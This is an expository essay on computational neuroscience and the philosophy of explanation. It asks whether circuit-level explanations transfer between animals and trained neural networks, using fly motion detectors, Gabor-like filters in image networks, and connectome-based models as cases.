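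The predictions about wiring are more limited. Units that the task requires should combine the same signals, with the same signs and relative delays, as their counterparts in the animal. The weights need not match, because rescaling or duplicating units changes the weights without changing the calculation. Yamins and Nayebi cite experiments by Ann Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks, whose units feed back into each other. On harder tasks, separately trained networks became more alike in their activity and less alike in their weights. The argument also does not imply that a network will multiply signals as a T4 cell does.

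If a shared problem produces a shared circuit, training the same network again from new random weights should produce the same required units. The match should be closer on harder tasks and looser in networks with many spare units. If a small network trained on a demanding task developed a different circuit each time, that would be strong evidence against this view.

Ablation should also have the same effect as in the animal. In a minimal network, no other unit can replace a required one, so removing the units that resemble T4 cells should abolish only the responses to moving bright edges, as in flies. The test must remove every copy of these units, because identical units count as one in Yamins and Nayebi's theorems and a remaining copy could still carry the signal. If the network still detects moving bright edges without any of them, the task does not require those units.

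## The views that resemblance alone is not enough

Two groups of researchers doubt that an explanation carries over between an animal's circuit and a network just because both solve the same problem. Philosophers who study mechanisms want someone to match the parts named in the explanation to parts of the network. Many scientists who train networks accept explaining a circuit by the problem it solves, but expect the explanation to carry over only as far as the network's task, inputs, noise and wiring resemble the animal's.

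### Matching a model to a mechanism

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argued that a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism responsible. Without that mapping, the model only redescribes the phenomenon, however well it predicts. Similarly, a table of past tides can predict the next high tide, but it doesn't explain the tides because it leaves out the Moon.

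Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues against the requirement and describes its two parts. The model's variables must correspond to components of the mechanism, or to their activities, properties or organisation. The mathematical dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the components. In a separate paper, Kaplan read the requirement leniently, so that one variable matching one component could be enough, but he added that an explanation improves as the model includes more of the relevant detail. Almost any vision network passes on the lenient reading, because its inputs correspond to photoreceptors, so the point about detail matters more here.

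Kaplan and Craver wrote about models of brains, but when someone uses a fly's circuit to explain a trained network, the model comes from the animal and the mechanism is inside the network. For the correlator to explain a motion network in this sense, some part of the network has to carry a delayed copy of one input, and some part has to combine that copy with the neighbouring input. Lengthening the delay also has to change the output as the formula predicts. A matching tuning curve doesn't directly show that any of these conditions are met.

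Craver returned to the subject in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, written with Colaço, Poldrack and other neuroscientists and philosophers. They describe a program that finds edges by subtracting a broad bell-shaped blur of an image from a narrow one. The program may work well, but they call it "an extra step" to say that cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between eye and cortex, find edges by the same subtraction. Someone who applies an explanation of a fly's circuit to a network takes the same extra step in the other direction.

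### Squaring in place of multiplying

The correlator shows why that step needs its own evidence. With a prime again marking a delayed signal, its output is a′b − ab′. A second detector, a crude version of the motion energy model, adds the signals in pairs, squares each sum and subtracts:

(a′ + b)² − (a + b′)² = 2(a′b − ab′) + (a′² − a²) + (b² − b′²)

Under a steady stimulus, the last two brackets average to zero because a delay doesn't change a signal's average square. That leaves exactly twice the correlator's average output. Unlike the expansion for weak signals, this identity holds at any contrast. Artificial units can also implement the second detector easily, because it never multiplies one signal by another.

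For the grating that repeats every 30° and flickers at 4 Hz, with a delay of 50 ms, the correlator's output is a constant 0.82. The squaring detector's output, halved to put it on the same scale, also averages 0.82, but it swings between 0 and 1.65 eight times a second. An experimenter who averaged over a second or more would find identical tuning curves for the two detectors.

Removing a part reveals another difference between the detectors. Each detector has two halves, one for each direction of motion. The table shows the average output before and after removing the half that responds best to motion from b to a.

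| Condition | Correlator | Squaring detector |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves, motion from a to b | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Both halves, motion from b to a | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| One half left, motion from a to b | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| One half left, motion from b to a | −0.33 | 0.17 |
| One half left, flicker at a only | 0 | 0.25 |

The damaged correlator still gives opposite signs for opposite directions. The damaged squaring detector gives a positive output for both directions, and even for a single stationary point that flickers. A researcher who had seen only the intact detectors and mistook the squaring detector for a correlator would predict the wrong result for the ablation.

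Mapping the receptive field might not reveal the mistake. Clark and Fitzgerald report that direction-selective cells in the mammalian cortex, the retina and the fly have receptive fields slanted in space and time, like the filters of the motion energy model, which squares the filter outputs. But they note that models based on changing electrical conductances can produce both slanted receptive fields and something close to multiplication. A slanted field in a trained network is therefore compatible with either squaring or multiplication. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to follow the response within each stimulus cycle, stimulate one point at a time or remove parts of the network.

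The correlator's formula still explains the average output of both detectors, but it can't explain the squaring detector's intermediate steps.

### How closely the parts must match

Ross thinks that a model can explain without naming parts at all. Her example is the firing of a nerve cell. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley had described it with equations for the voltage and the ion channels, and in the early 1960s Richard FitzHugh reduced these to a model with two variables:

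dV/dt = f(V, n)

dn/dt = g(V, n)

Here V combines the factors that drive the voltage up, and n combines those that bring it back down. Neurons with quite different ion channels follow the same kind of path when V is plotted against n. Ross argues that since these neurons have no physical structure in common, an explanation of their shared behaviour doesn't depend on one. Her argument is close to Chirimuuta's case for explaining the Gabor filter by efficient coding.

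The argument is a good one when the question is why many different neurons, or many different motion detectors, behave alike, because a list of parts from one of them does little to explain the similarity. But predicting what will happen when a particular unit goes silent requires knowing what that unit contributes, as the lower rows of the table show.

Cao and Yamins keep the mapping requirement but loosen it. They point out that neuroscientists already compare brains that do not match neuron for neuron when they combine data from several animals. They propose judging a trained network by the same kind of mapping that researchers use between animals. They also require the model to be "runnable", meaning that it includes enough of the causal structure to produce the behaviour itself. They conclude that, by these criteria, some networks trained on images are reasonably good mechanistic models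 of the primate visual system.

How much this helps depends on what the measurements leave out. Cao and Yamins observe that physiologists often average nerve impulses over time, over cells or over repeated trials, and that anyone who explains behaviour with such data assumes the data are detailed enough. They may be for many purposes, but averaging over time removes the difference between the two motion detectors. Cao and Yamins would also replace the usual formula for a unit if physiologists established a better one. The T4 cell, which multiplies by changing its electrical resistance, might provide one.

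Colaço and colleagues argue that a mismatch between a model and the brain matters only when it concerns a feature that someone attributes to the brain. A difference between the number of units in a layer and the number of neurons in the matching brain area is harmless, because nobody claims the two are equal. But many people claim that successive layers correspond to successive areas of the visual system, and that claim could be false. Colaço and colleagues cite work by Sexton and Love, who translated recorded brain activity into the activity of a network's layers and checked how well the network then categorised images. Even activity from early visual areas supported the network's performance only when it went into a late layer. This result casts doubt on the idea that brain and network pass through the same stages, an idea based largely on how well each layer predicted the responses of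 neurons.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx* (August 2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly and got the fly to walk. They built the model from the connectome, or wiring diagram, of the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. They set the strength of each connection based on the number of synapses, and its sign based on the chemical that the sending neuron releases.

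The simulated fly had 148 sensors reporting the angles of its legs and trunk and how these were changing. Random weights passed these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally responds to touch, chemicals or posture. A separate artificial network, the decoder, turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs. Brunton and colleagues trained only this decoder, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn a higher score. The decoder earned a higher score for reproducing the recorded leg movements of real flies.

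The model, in which a worm's brain controlled a fly's body, walked with realistic joint angles and well-coordinated legs. Yet worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues call their model biologically meaningless and conclude that it reveals nothing about either animal. They argue that reinforcement learning can fit complex behaviour even when the model's biological constraints are wrong, and that an unrealistic connection between brain and body spoils the whole model even if each is accurate on its own.

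They suggest that the worm's wiring merely supplied a rich set of signals for the decoder to mix, and that a randomly connected network would have done as well. A little trigonometry shows why this is plausible. Walking is cyclic, so each joint needs a command that rises and falls at the stepping rate with its own timing. Suppose the network supplies just two signals at that rate, sin(ωt) and cos(ωt). A decoder can then produce a wave of any size A and any phase δ, because

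A·sin(ωt + δ) = (A·cos δ)·sin(ωt) + (A·sin δ)·cos(ωt)

For example, a wave of size 2 that runs 30° ahead is the sum of 1.73 times the first signal and 1 times the second. Faster signals can adjust the wave's shape. The activity of the simulated worm neurons was highly cyclic because the stepping legs drove it through the sensors.

The reviewers, whose comments *eLife* published with the study, accepted the basic point but wanted more evidence. One noted that Brunton and colleagues had not run the obvious control of shuffling the worm's connections or replacing them with random ones, so the claim about random networks remains a prediction. Another pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, and that the wiring might contain circuits useful for any rhythm. A third asked how anyone could have detected the problem if the model had contained a fly's brain and sensible sensory connections.

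That last question is the hardest, because most models of this kind have faults that are less obvious than a mix of two species. Brunton and colleagues recommend working closely with experimenters and judging a model by its testable predictions. They say that connectome-based models that also use other biological data have had some success in predicting receptive fields and motor rhythms.

The study shows that, for trained networks in general, lifelike behaviour is not enough to infer a lifelike mechanism. It is weaker evidence about cases where individual units have the tuning of an animal's neurons, because the worm's connections never changed and nobody reported a match with fly neurons. Imitating a stretch of walking may also be an easy task. If so, even those who expect hard tasks to force networks and brains into the same solution would not have expected a shared solution here.

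### Explanations with conditions attached

Scientists who train networks as models of the brain often use them to ask why the brain works as it does. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, compare networks optimised for a task with people performing the same task. If the two show the same behaviour or neural properties, the task may explain why the brain has them. Kanwisher and colleagues see recent successes for this strategy in vision and hearing.

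A network can help explain why neurons have a property even if its parts do not match the brain's, but the explanation depends on how the network was trained. For example, Clark and Fitzgerald describe a network trained on moving natural images that developed a preference for horizontal and vertical motion, in much the same pattern as neurons in the cortex. Natural scenery is therefore a plausible reason for the preference in both.

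The goal matters as much as the images do. Clark and Fitzgerald compare a system that has to preserve information about motion with one that has to estimate velocity. If leftward and rightward motion are equally likely, direction is one bit of information, while a precise speed may take many bits, so the first system should favour speed. If the second system knows the speed v but has to guess the direction, it is exactly right half the time and wrong by 2v the other half, which gives a root mean square error of √(½ × 0 + ½ × 4v²), or about 1.41v. Always answering "zero" would give a smaller error of v. The single bit about direction is therefore more useful for estimating velocity than all the bits about speed.

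The distribution of brightness determines which signals are useful for detecting motion. If every point in a scene is equally likely to be 1 unit brighter or 1 unit darker than average, the average cube of its contrast is zero. If a quarter of the points are 3 units brighter than average and the rest are 1 unit darker, the mean contrast is still zero, but the average cube is 27/4 − 3/4, or 6. Natural scenes are lopsided in this way, with a few very bright points and many slightly dark ones, which is why products of three signals can help reveal motion. If light and dark were interchangeable, swapping them would reverse the sign of every such product, so the products would average to zero whichever way the scene moved, and a network trained on such scenes would gain nothing from using them.

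Similar visual surroundings do not guarantee the same solution. Models that Fitzgerald and Clark trained on natural scenes responded to three-point patterns much as flies and fish do, while people respond to the same patterns differently. Another model, built from the inputs to the fly's direction-selective neurons, resembled the fly most closely when its training included a lot of noise. A network whose connections were limited to those of a mouse's retina learned to report the direction of moving dots, and some of its units came to resemble two of the retina's cell types, the starburst amacrine cells and the direction-selective ganglion cells. The task and the wiring together were enough to produce this resemblance, but the result doesn't show what either would have produced alone.

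Clark and Fitzgerald's review covers several theories of what motion vision is optimised for and finds that none has dominated the field. The theory that neurons pack in as much information as possible helps explain why a cortical cell's preference for motion is related to its colour selectivity and the size of its receptive field. The theory that the visual system makes best guesses from uncertain evidence accounts for how people misjudge the motion of faint patterns, because weak evidence does less to override the expectation that most things stand still. A third theory, that neurons keep the information that helps predict what comes next, fits the retina impressively well. Each theory adds different goals and constraints for a different animal or stage of processing.

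They also warn that when a network develops a feature through optimisation, this shows only that its training conditions are sufficient to produce the feature. Other conditions might be sufficient too, and it is hard to know how many. A correlator in a fly and one in a network could therefore have different causes, so an explanation of one may not apply to the other.

### Whether the conditions are part of the problem

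People who think that a shared problem produces a shared circuit can accept most of this. In Potters and Bialek's theory, the best motion detector depends on the noise in the photoreceptors, the structure of the scenery and the way the animal turns. On that account, these details are part of the problem, even though the label "estimating motion" leaves them out, so anyone who thinks problems shape circuits would expect them to matter.

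The reply is convincing for task, scenery and noise, which a researcher can describe without knowing anything about the animal's circuit. It is weaker for wiring. A diagram of which cells connect to which is a large part of the solution, so a researcher who builds it into a network supplies some of the answer before training starts. A table of connections between named cell types supplies far more of the answer than a general limit does. Examples of general limits are a cap on the number of units and a rule that connections run only between neighbouring points, which restrict the network without pointing to a particular circuit.

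Adding conditions after the fact is also risky, because whenever a network fails to resemble the animal, someone can blame a difference that nobody had listed. Clark and Fitzgerald make a similar point about optimality. They think a circuit is almost certainly not optimal for any goal that scientists can currently write down, but almost certainly is optimal if one counts every biophysical, developmental and evolutionary influence. An appeal to shared conditions is informative only if the researcher names the conditions before training the network and then varies them one at a time.

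### Five questions on which the views part

The three views lead to different expectations about experiments on trained networks, and five questions bring out the differences.

1. What produces the filters? If efficient coding or object recognition calls for Gabor-like filters, changing the goal should change them. They might instead come from the statistics of photographs or from the layout of the network, and would then appear under many different goals.

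2. How much of an animal's wiring must researchers build in? A network that developed fly-like motion detectors from the task alone would be strong support for the idea that the problem shapes the circuit. If the detectors appeared only in connectome-constrained networks, whose connections come from a measured wiring diagram, the conditional view would fit better.

3. Does similar performance mean a similar operation? Two networks could locate sounds equally well, one by detecting coincidences between the ears and the other by equalization–cancellation, which delays one ear's signal to match the other and then subtracts. Those who insist on mapping parts expect such cases to be common. Those who argue from shared problems expect them to become rarer as the task gets harder.

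4. Does training again give the same circuit? Researchers have trained the same connectome-constrained model of the fly many times from different starting values, so this is open to direct test. Different circuits with equally good performance would mean that the task and the wiring together still leave the mechanism undecided.

5. Does a unit's tuning reveal its job? In the 1980s Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained a network to judge the curvature of surfaces from their shading, and it developed units with the tuning of bar and edge detectors. If tuning is a poor guide to what a unit contributes, a familiar receptive field in a trained network says little about its role until someone traces where its output goes or removes it.

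## What produces Gabor-like filters in trained networks

When a network learns to label photographs, its goal, its training images or its fixed layout of units could be why its filters look like those of simple cells. To find out which, researchers have changed the goal and the images separately, and narrowed or widened single layers.

### A description with few active patterns

In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described a program that had nothing to recognise. Its only job was to describe small patches of photographs accurately while using as few patterns as possible, an approach known as sparse coding. The program treats the brightness I of each patch as a weighted sum of patterns:

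I(x, y) ≈ a₁φ₁(x, y) + a₂φ₂(x, y) + …

The patterns φ are the same for every patch, while the activities a change from patch to patch. Training looks for the patterns and activities that make this cost as small as possible:

E = Σ(I − Î)² + β·Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first sum runs over the pixels and measures the reconstruction error, where Î is the weighted sum of patterns. The second runs over the patterns and penalises activity. β sets the weight of the penalty, and σ sets its scale. Olshausen and Field tried several functions for S, including |x| and log(1 + x²), and got similar results with each.

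These penalties are lower when activity is concentrated in fewer patterns. With S = log(1 + x²) and σ = 1, two patterns with an activity of 1 each have a total penalty of 1.39 (0.69 each). A single pattern with an activity of 1.41 has the same total squared activity but a penalty of only 1.10.

Training alternates between two steps. For each patch, the program holds the patterns fixed and adjusts the activities until E has almost stopped falling. After every 100 patches, it changes each pattern a little:

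φᵢ ← φᵢ + η · mean of aᵢ(I − Î)

Each pattern thus moves towards whatever the reconstruction missed while that pattern was active. The program also rescales the patterns to keep the variance of their activities equal. Otherwise it could reduce the penalty just by making the patterns stronger and the activities weaker.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 initially random patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of the patterns had become small groups of stripes with various positions, angles and widths. When they mapped the receptive fields with single spots of light, as a physiologist might, the fields looked much like the patterns. The fields were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells, and responded to a somewhat narrower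 range of stripe widths than simple cells do.

The program learned striped filters because it was trained on photographs. When Olshausen and Field trained the same program on artificial images, it learned single dots from images made of a few random dots, and gratings from images made of a few full-width gratings. Photographs contain edges, and a localised filter at the right angle can describe a stretch of edge almost by itself, while it would take many gratings that fill the patch to do the same.

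Principal component analysis, an older method, shows that edges matter more here than correlations between pairs of pixels. It finds mutually perpendicular patterns, ordered by how much of the variation between patches each accounts for. For photographs, these patterns are waves that fill the whole patch, from coarse to fine. Shifting each wave that makes up the photographs by a random amount destroys the edges but preserves the pairwise correlations, and the patterns look the same afterwards. The method uses only those correlations, so it can't find localised filters.

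Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski published a closely related result in 1997 using independent component analysis, which searches for filters whose outputs are as independent of each other as possible. Mixtures of independent signals usually have a distribution closer to a bell curve than the signals themselves do, so the program can search for outputs whose distributions are least like a bell curve. In natural scenes, it found edge filters. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant group the two methods together in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025), because requiring independence also leads to sparse outputs when there are as many outputs as inputs.

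Both methods show that an efficient description of photographs is enough to produce filters like those of simple cells, but not that it is necessary. Olshausen and Field noted that their program didn't account for direction selectivity or for the more nonlinear cells later in the visual pathway.

### Filters from labelling photographs

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published AlexNet, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square. After training, many were striped patches with different angles and stripe widths, and others were coloured blobs or edges. The training used no penalty on activity and did not require the network to reconstruct its input.

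Gabor-like filters can emerge without an explicit demand for efficiency, as they did in AlexNet. Cao and Yamins's account of V1 would suggest that recognising objects calls for such filters, but AlexNet does not establish this. Like Olshausen and Field's program, it was trained on photographs, which could also explain the filters. Some of their localisation was also built in, because each filter received input from only a small window of the image.

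### Random labels

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, tested whether learning to recognise categories produces Gabor-like filters by training networks to memorise randomly assigned labels. A picture of a frog might be labelled a truck, so the labels did not correspond to real categories that particular filters could help the networks recognise.

To compare filters, they measured how strongly a whole layer responds to each principal component of the image patches. If w is a filter and u a component, the layer's energy for that component is

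e² = average over all filters of (w · u)²

The components run from coarse waves to fine ones, so the list of energies, called the energy profile, shows how sensitive the layer is to different stripe widths. Untrained layers are about equally sensitive to all widths. Trained layers are most sensitive to intermediate widths, and their profiles hardly depend on the random starting weights, with correlations of 0.97 or more between runs. Correlations between VGG and ResNet, two widely used image networks with different designs, were 0.80 to 0.92.

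The profiles were also similar when the networks were trained on random labels. For VGG networks trained on two collections of small photographs and one of celebrity faces, the correlations between profiles learned with true labels and with random labels were 0.90 to 0.96.

Chowers and Weiss explained this with a much simpler network, which has two layers and no nonlinearity. Let s be the strength of a component in the training images, t the number of training steps and η the step size. If the labels are unrelated to the individual components, the layer's energy for that component is proportional to

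e = [1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵗ] / s

With random labels, the network can exploit only accidental correlations between labels and images, and stronger components produce larger accidents. Gradient descent also fits the strong components faster. With η = 0.005, three components of different strengths develop as follows:

| Training steps | Coarse (s = 10) | Intermediate (s = 1) | Fine (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
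| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

After one training step, the layer responds mostly to coarse waves because photographs contain so much of them. After very long training, its sensitivity to each component is inversely proportional to that component's strength, so all components are equally strong in its output, an effect engineers call whitening. In between, the layer is most sensitive to waves of intermediate width, as in real networks.

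The formula fits real, nonlinear networks well. Adjusting only the number of steps, Chowers and Weiss found correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between its predictions and trained profiles. They also confirmed the assumption about labels by showing that hardly any component correlated with the category in two collections of photographs. When they broke that assumption by relabelling images according to how much of one component they contained, the profiles with true and random labels no longer resembled each other. So a task can shape the first layer, but ordinary object labels have little effect on it.

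The energy profile does not determine the shape of individual filters, though. With two components and two filters, the layer's energy is ½ for each component if each filter matches a different component, but also if the filters are the sum and difference of the components, each divided by √2. Similarly, a layer of full-width gratings could have the same profile as a layer of Gabor filters. The VGG filters in the random-label experiments were also only 3 pixels across, too small to show several stripes that fade out. The experiments therefore explain the sensitivity to different stripe widths, but not why filters are localised.

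Olshausen and Field's work explains much of what Chowers and Weiss's formula leaves out. They whitened their photographs before training, which flattened the differences in strength that the formula depends on, and their sparse code then learned localised stripes. The two results explain different features of a Gabor filter, and only the feature Chowers and Weiss measured has been tested with random labels.

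### Networks with a frozen first layer

Chowers and Weiss also froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained the rest of the network on true labels. Accuracy differed somewhat from full training in shallower VGG networks but was almost the same in deep ones, where the later layers had learned to make up for the poor filters.

A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours contains 27 numbers, and a VGG network's first layer takes 64 different weighted sums of them. Even with random weights, these sums almost always contain enough information to recover all 27 numbers, at least before the nonlinearity, so the later layers lose little. In the terms of Yamins and Nayebi's theorems, the task does not require these particular units, and the theorems do not imply that they must match anything in an animal.

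Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026) found a clearer benefit from well-chosen inputs in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*. They trained networks to recognise spoken digits, hand gestures and objects. Each unit received either related inputs, such as neighbouring sound frequencies, or the same number of inputs chosen at random. Related inputs gave better accuracy, but only if the grouping suited the task. Grouping inputs by direction of motion helped with gestures but not with objects, while grouping them by position did the reverse. Scrambling the order of the sound frequencies before grouping them removed the benefit.

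The units in these networks have their own internal memory, and Adorante and colleagues varied the units' complexity. With the most complex units, the advantage disappeared for digits and shrank for gestures. Similarly, spare capacity elsewhere in Chowers and Weiss's deep networks seems to compensate for poor inputs. An animal with few neurons to spare would gain more from good receptive fields.

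Adorante and colleagues chose which inputs each unit received and let training set the weights, so they didn't test Gabor filters directly. They also gave every unit all the sound frequencies and added a penalty that pushed weights towards zero. Many units then became selective for a band of frequencies. Accuracy improved but stayed well below that of the networks with built-in groups, so encouraging sparse connections in general recovered only part of the benefit.

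### A narrow layer makes filters round

In the mammalian eye, the cells that send signals to the brain mostly have round receptive fields. Light in the centre excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the reverse. Oriented fields appear later, in V1. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) proposed that this difference arises because the optic nerve has room for only a limited number of fibres.

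Lindsey and colleagues trained a convolutional network to label small greyscale photographs. Two layers represented the retina, and the layers after them represented the visual areas of the brain. The second retinal layer had between 1 and 32 channels, where a channel is one filter applied at every position. With 32 channels, most of that layer's receptive fields were oriented. With 4, 2 or 1, they were round, with a centre and an opposing surround, and oriented fields appeared in the next layer. When the researchers used two consecutive layers with few channels to represent the retina and the relay between eye and cortex, both developed round fields.

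The width of the layer decided where the oriented filters appeared, since the goal and the photographs were the same throughout. A likely reason is that a single channel with a vertically striped filter would miss horizontal edges, while a round filter responds to edges at any angle. A layer with 32 channels has room for filters at many angles.

In a convolutional layer, fewer channels means both fewer units and fewer types of filter. To separate the two, Lindsey and colleagues let every unit in the narrow layer have its own weights. The receptive fields were still round, so their shape came from the small number of units rather than the small number of filter types.

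Lindsey and colleagues also found that units with oriented receptive fields mostly received input from units with round fields lying along the preferred edge, much as Hubel and Wiesel had suggested for simple cells. This is a match in both parts and connections, which philosophers of mechanism ask for, but Lindsey and colleagues warned that there was no evidence that the brain's detailed circuitry matches their simulation.

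The number of layers after the bottleneck also mattered. With several, the retinal layer passed on a fairly complete, nearly linear version of the image. With few, its processing became more nonlinear and picked out features useful for predicting the labels. Lindsey and colleagues predicted a similar difference between the retinas of primates and those of animals with smaller brains, such as frogs and salamanders. When no convolutional layer followed the bottleneck, the filters' shapes varied from one training run to the next.

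Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie Symmetries in Functional Architectures Learned by CNNs*, found the same order of filters in a different network. They put a single filter in front of an image network, and training on labelled photographs made that filter round, with a centre and a surround. The filters in the next layer all became sharply oriented and fitted Gabor functions. Networks without this added filter usually have some round filters mixed in with the oriented ones.

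### Localised filters without a sparsity penalty

None of these experiments explains how gradient descent arrives at a localised filter when the loss does not explicitly require one. Lufkin and colleagues explained this for the smallest case, a network with a single unit, building on a 2022 study by Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt. The unit receives a row of inputs and must distinguish two kinds of signal. In one kind, only close neighbours in the row have similar values, and in the other the similarity extends further.

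Early in training, the unit's weights w change approximately as

dw/dt ∝ φ(Σ₁w / √(w · Σ₁w)) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w

The tables Σ₀ and Σ₁ show how strongly each pair of inputs varies together in the two kinds of signal. In the first term, Σ₁ smooths the weights over neighbouring inputs, and the function φ then amplifies the result. The shape of φ determines whether the filter becomes localised. The second term keeps the weights from growing without limit.

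Suppose the smoothed weights at two positions are 0.5 and 0.25, a ratio of 2. If φ(a) = a + a³, they become 0.625 and 0.266, and the ratio rises to 2.35. Large weights grow relative to small ones, and the filter shrinks to a bump. If φ(a) = a − a³, the ratio falls to 1.6, and the weights spread out into a wave or a flat line.

The shape of φ depends on the distribution of the input values, in particular on its excess kurtosis. This is the average of x⁴ divided by the square of the average of x², minus 3. A bell curve has an excess kurtosis of 0. If every input is 1 or −1, the excess kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible value. If nine inputs in ten are 0 and the rest are plus or minus 3.16, the excess kurtosis is 7. Lufkin and colleagues predicted localised filters when the excess kurtosis is clearly negative and none when it is clearly positive.

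Simulations agreed with the theory. Across 30 random starts, the outcome depended on the data and hardly at all on the starting weights. For inputs of 1 and −1, the theory also predicted the bump's exact position in 26 of 28 runs. Networks with ten hidden units mostly followed the same rule, although some filters stayed spread out when the output weights could also change.

The theory shows that a network can develop localised filters without any pressure to be efficient. For inputs with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, however, it predicts that a trained network would not develop them. Independent component analysis, an efficiency method, did find localised filters on these inputs, because it can use any departure from a bell curve. Lufkin and colleagues suggest using natural images to study this difference.

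It is uncertain how well the theory describes AlexNet. It assumes that swapping light and dark leaves the statistics of the images unchanged, but the distribution of brightness in natural scenes is skewed. The filters it produces are also not selective for orientation, so the theory explains why a Gabor filter fades out at its edges but not why it has stripes at a particular angle.

### Patterns in deeper layers

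The filters in the deeper layers of ordinary convolutional networks look like noise. Each filter has a separate grid of weights for every channel in the previous layer, and no grid makes much sense alone. Many newer networks instead use depthwise layers, in which each channel has one grid and a separate step mixes the channels.

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected more than a million depthwise filters for each of two sizes and found clear patterns at every depth. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to reduce each filter to a single number. Similar filters received similar numbers, and about ten patterns stood out. The most common were differences of Gaussians (a narrow bell-shaped bump minus a broad one) and the same shapes with signs reversed. Others were crosses and the first derivatives of these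 shapes, which have a bright side and a dark side like an edge detector. Second derivatives, which look like short bars, were rare.

The method could classify more than 95 per cent of the filters in a small ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The share was 82 to 98 per cent for the listed ConvNeXt V2 models, about 80 per cent for two other designs, and only 57 per cent for ConvMixer, whose filters were noisier.

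The match is loose, because a filter could count if its correlation with one of the reconstructed patterns was as low as 0.7, which leaves about half of the variation in its weights unexplained. Even so, 49 random weights would almost never correlate that strongly with a given pattern. Their correlation would typically be around 0.14 in magnitude.

The most common patterns are round, so they resemble those in the retina more than those in V1. Babaiee and colleagues left out these networks' first layer, which divides the image into blocks as vision transformers, a newer family of image networks, do. They note that this layer learns Gabor-like filters, as AlexNet's first layer did.

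The deeper patterns seem to depend on more than the basic statistics of photographs. When Babaiee and colleagues trained ConvMixer on only ten ImageNet categories and let it memorise them, its filters showed no clear patterns. Training on CIFAR-10, a small collection of photographs that Chowers and Weiss also used, gave the same result. Babaiee and colleagues suspect that the patterns require a general understanding of images, not just memorisation. If so, the patterns should disappear when the labels are random, because a network can only memorise random labels. Training on all of ImageNet with shuffled labels would show whether the patterns depend on the variety of the images or the meaning of the labels.

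In another experiment, Babaiee and colleagues started ConvMixer with these patterns instead of random weights. After 50 rounds of training, its accuracy was 69.0 per cent, compared with 66.4 per cent when it started with random weights. This was a single run, but it suggests that the patterns are useful as well as common.

### How well Gabor filters describe V1

The comparison also depends on how well Gabor filters describe the animal's neurons. In *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* (2024), Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues recorded from cats looking at thousands of natural photographs and estimated each neuron's filter without assuming its shape. Gabor functions fitted most of the filters well, but many neurons had receptive fields with no preferred orientation, some of them round.

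A model of a neuron needs more than a well-fitted filter, because the neuron's response also depends on what happens after the filtering. *Convolutional neural network models of V1 responses to complex patterns* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared complete models of about 2,000 neurons in two macaque monkeys. The monkeys saw thousands of black-and-white shapes, including bars, curves, corners and crosses. The researchers fitted each model to a neuron's responses to some of the shapes and tested it on others.

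The Gabor models used one filter followed by a threshold and squaring, a pair of filters with squared outputs, as in the motion energy model, or a mixture of these. The network compared with them had one convolutional layer with nine filters, a threshold, and a step that kept the strongest response in each neighbourhood. The network outperformed the Gabor models throughout. For neurons in one monkey that responded well to bars and gratings, it explained 27 per cent more of the predictable variation than the Gabor models when the shapes were only bars and gratings, and 48 per cent more when all shapes were included.

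Zhang and colleagues then changed the network one piece at a time to find out why it predicted better. Replacing the threshold with plain squaring made the predictions worse. Repeating the same filter at neighbouring positions helped much more than adding filters of different shapes. The Gabor models seem to have predicted less accurately mainly because of how they processed their filters' outputs.

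They also tried to predict the neurons' responses from each layer of VGG19, a deep network already trained to label photographs. The best predictions came from around its fifth convolutional layer. Its early layers did worse, although Gabor-like filters usually appear in the first layer of such networks. The likeness between first-layer filters and simple cells is therefore a poor guide to which part of a network corresponds to V1. The result also means that recognition could still matter in V1, as Cao and Yamins argue, because the random-label experiments measured only the first layer.

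### Whether an explanation from images transfers

One objection is that if a filter develops even when the labels are meaningless, finding it in a network can't be evidence that the network solves a task as an animal does. This objection holds for ordinary object labels and the energy profile. It is weaker for the other features of Gabor filters, which nobody in these studies tested with random labels, and for the deeper patterns in ConvNeXt and related networks, which vanished when the network could memorise its training set.

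Those who expect explanations to carry over from networks to animals can reply that the filters still have a shared cause, the statistics of natural images. A photograph of a forest and a cat's view of one are both full of edges, and in both, coarse variations in brightness are much stronger than fine ones. Olshausen and Field's artificial images show that different image statistics produce different filters under the same goal. An explanation based on image statistics can therefore apply to both networks and animals, even if their tasks differ.

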